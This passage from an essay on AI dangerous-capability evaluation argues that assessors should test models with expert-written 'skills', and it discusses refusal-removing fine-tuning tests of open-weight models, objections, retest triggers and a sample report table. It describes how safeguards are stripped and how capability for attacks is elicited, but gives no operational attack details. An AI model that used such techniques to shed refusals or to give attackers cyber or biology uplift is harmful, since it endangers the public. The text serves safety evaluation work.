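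The test was much more demanding than checking how often the released model refuses. But it took place before Anthropic launched the skills format, and the researchers describe their agent setups as simple. Many of the failures in cybersecurity came from poor time management, trouble with tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches. A skill or a better harness might prevent some of these failures. The results are good evidence that further training alone added little in cybersecurity, but they don't show how well the trained model would do with expert instructions.

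The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. The researchers didn't give those models the same training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were. This makes gpt-oss look relatively worse, which is the safer error. They also warn against relying only on comparisons, because if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can look acceptable while total risk grows.

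Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Thinking Machines has since tested its Inkling models after training them to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on weapons-related and cyber tasks, and four outside organisations found no capability that would meaningfully raise the risk. This test was milder than OpenAI's, since the published account describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. The account also doesn't mention skills.

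### Four objections

Assessors can often afford the computing. AISI estimates that a long run in one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, ten runs with a skill and ten without would cost about $920 for GLM-5.2 and $24 for DeepSeek. Expert time is the larger expense, which is a good reason to commission skills only for models that are already near a threshold.

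People publish too many skills for assessors to test each one on every model, but assessors can limit what they test. Most skills have nothing to do with dangerous tasks, and a model that has already crossed the highest threshold doesn't need retesting. Assessors can also screen new skills on harmless tasks that need similar abilities, and use the sensitive tests only for the skills that do well.

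One objection is that testing with the best skill overstates the risk. Many users would never find that skill, but a capable attacker might. A more serious objection is that skills may not help much with attacks. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 offensive security challenges with four levels of documentation, and reports a negative result. It suggests that skills add less when the environment already gives the agent plenty of reliable feedback, such as a clear error message after each failed attempt.

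With only 15 challenges, the interval would be about 18 points either way under the earlier assumptions, so the test could easily miss a useful skill. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that skills may matter more in biology, where an agent planning an experiment gets no immediate sign that a step is wrong. Assessors should also publish negative results, because those results would justify a smaller margin.

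The strongest objection to testing a dangerous skill is that testing could spread it. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their method and kept the modified weights private. A skill is harder to protect than weights because someone can copy a page of text in seconds. An outside assessor who tests a hosted model also has to send the skill to the host's servers, where it may remain in the logs. Assessors can use harmless substitutes where possible, restrict access to the real skill, and agree with the host beforehand to delete the logs. They should also stop improving a skill once the model has crossed the threshold, since a better version would only add to the danger.

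### When to retest

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after a material change to a model's training, architecture, tools, agent capabilities or form of release. Goemans and colleagues add that developers could watch agent leaderboards, GitHub and research papers for new techniques, and reassess models that are already in use. For skills, these ideas could become five triggers:

- A new skill adds at least 10 points on related harmless tasks for models from two different families.
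- A widely used harness changes how it loads skills, or gains a relevant tool.
- Someone publishes a version of the model with further training in a dangerous field.
- An incident or intelligence report shows that attackers are using a skill successfully.
- The developer plans to release the weights of a model that it has only hosted.

The 10-point rule is a judgement, but detecting a gain of that size takes about 96 tasks, which is manageable. A scheduled retest every six months would catch gradual improvements that don't set off a trigger.

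The tests must also stay comparable over time. *Evolve Where It Matters* found that the current SkillsBench shares only 79 of its 87 tasks with the version that *SkillRevise* used, and some of the shared tasks have changed too. If a test changes, assessors need to rerun the old skill on the new version of the test before concluding that a new skill is better.

If a hosted model gets a bad result, its developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can warn defenders and stop offering downloads, which slows the spread. Directories can remove the skill, though copies will remain. The developer should also take the result into account in its next release.

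### A minimum report

A useful report can be short. Here it is filled in for the DeepSeek illustration:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands |
| Safeguards and further training | Model as released, no further training |
| Test | 87 SkillsBench tasks, three runs per condition |
| User the test represents | Someone who can obtain a good skill for each task |
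| Skills | Chosen by people for each task; the agent had to open them |
| Score without skills | 26.9%, interval up to 9 points either way |
| Score with skills | 50.1%, interval up to 10 points either way |
| Threshold and margin | 45%, no margin |
| Result | Above the threshold with skills |
| Other skills or combinations tried | None |
| Details withheld | None |
| Next test | In six months, or after a trigger |

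If the assessors used no skills, they should say so in the report. In a sensitive field, the public version could give a range for each score and describe the skills only by type and source, while an independent reviewer checks the full version. In either case, the assessors should publish the date of their search for skills, so readers can tell how long others have had to write better ones.
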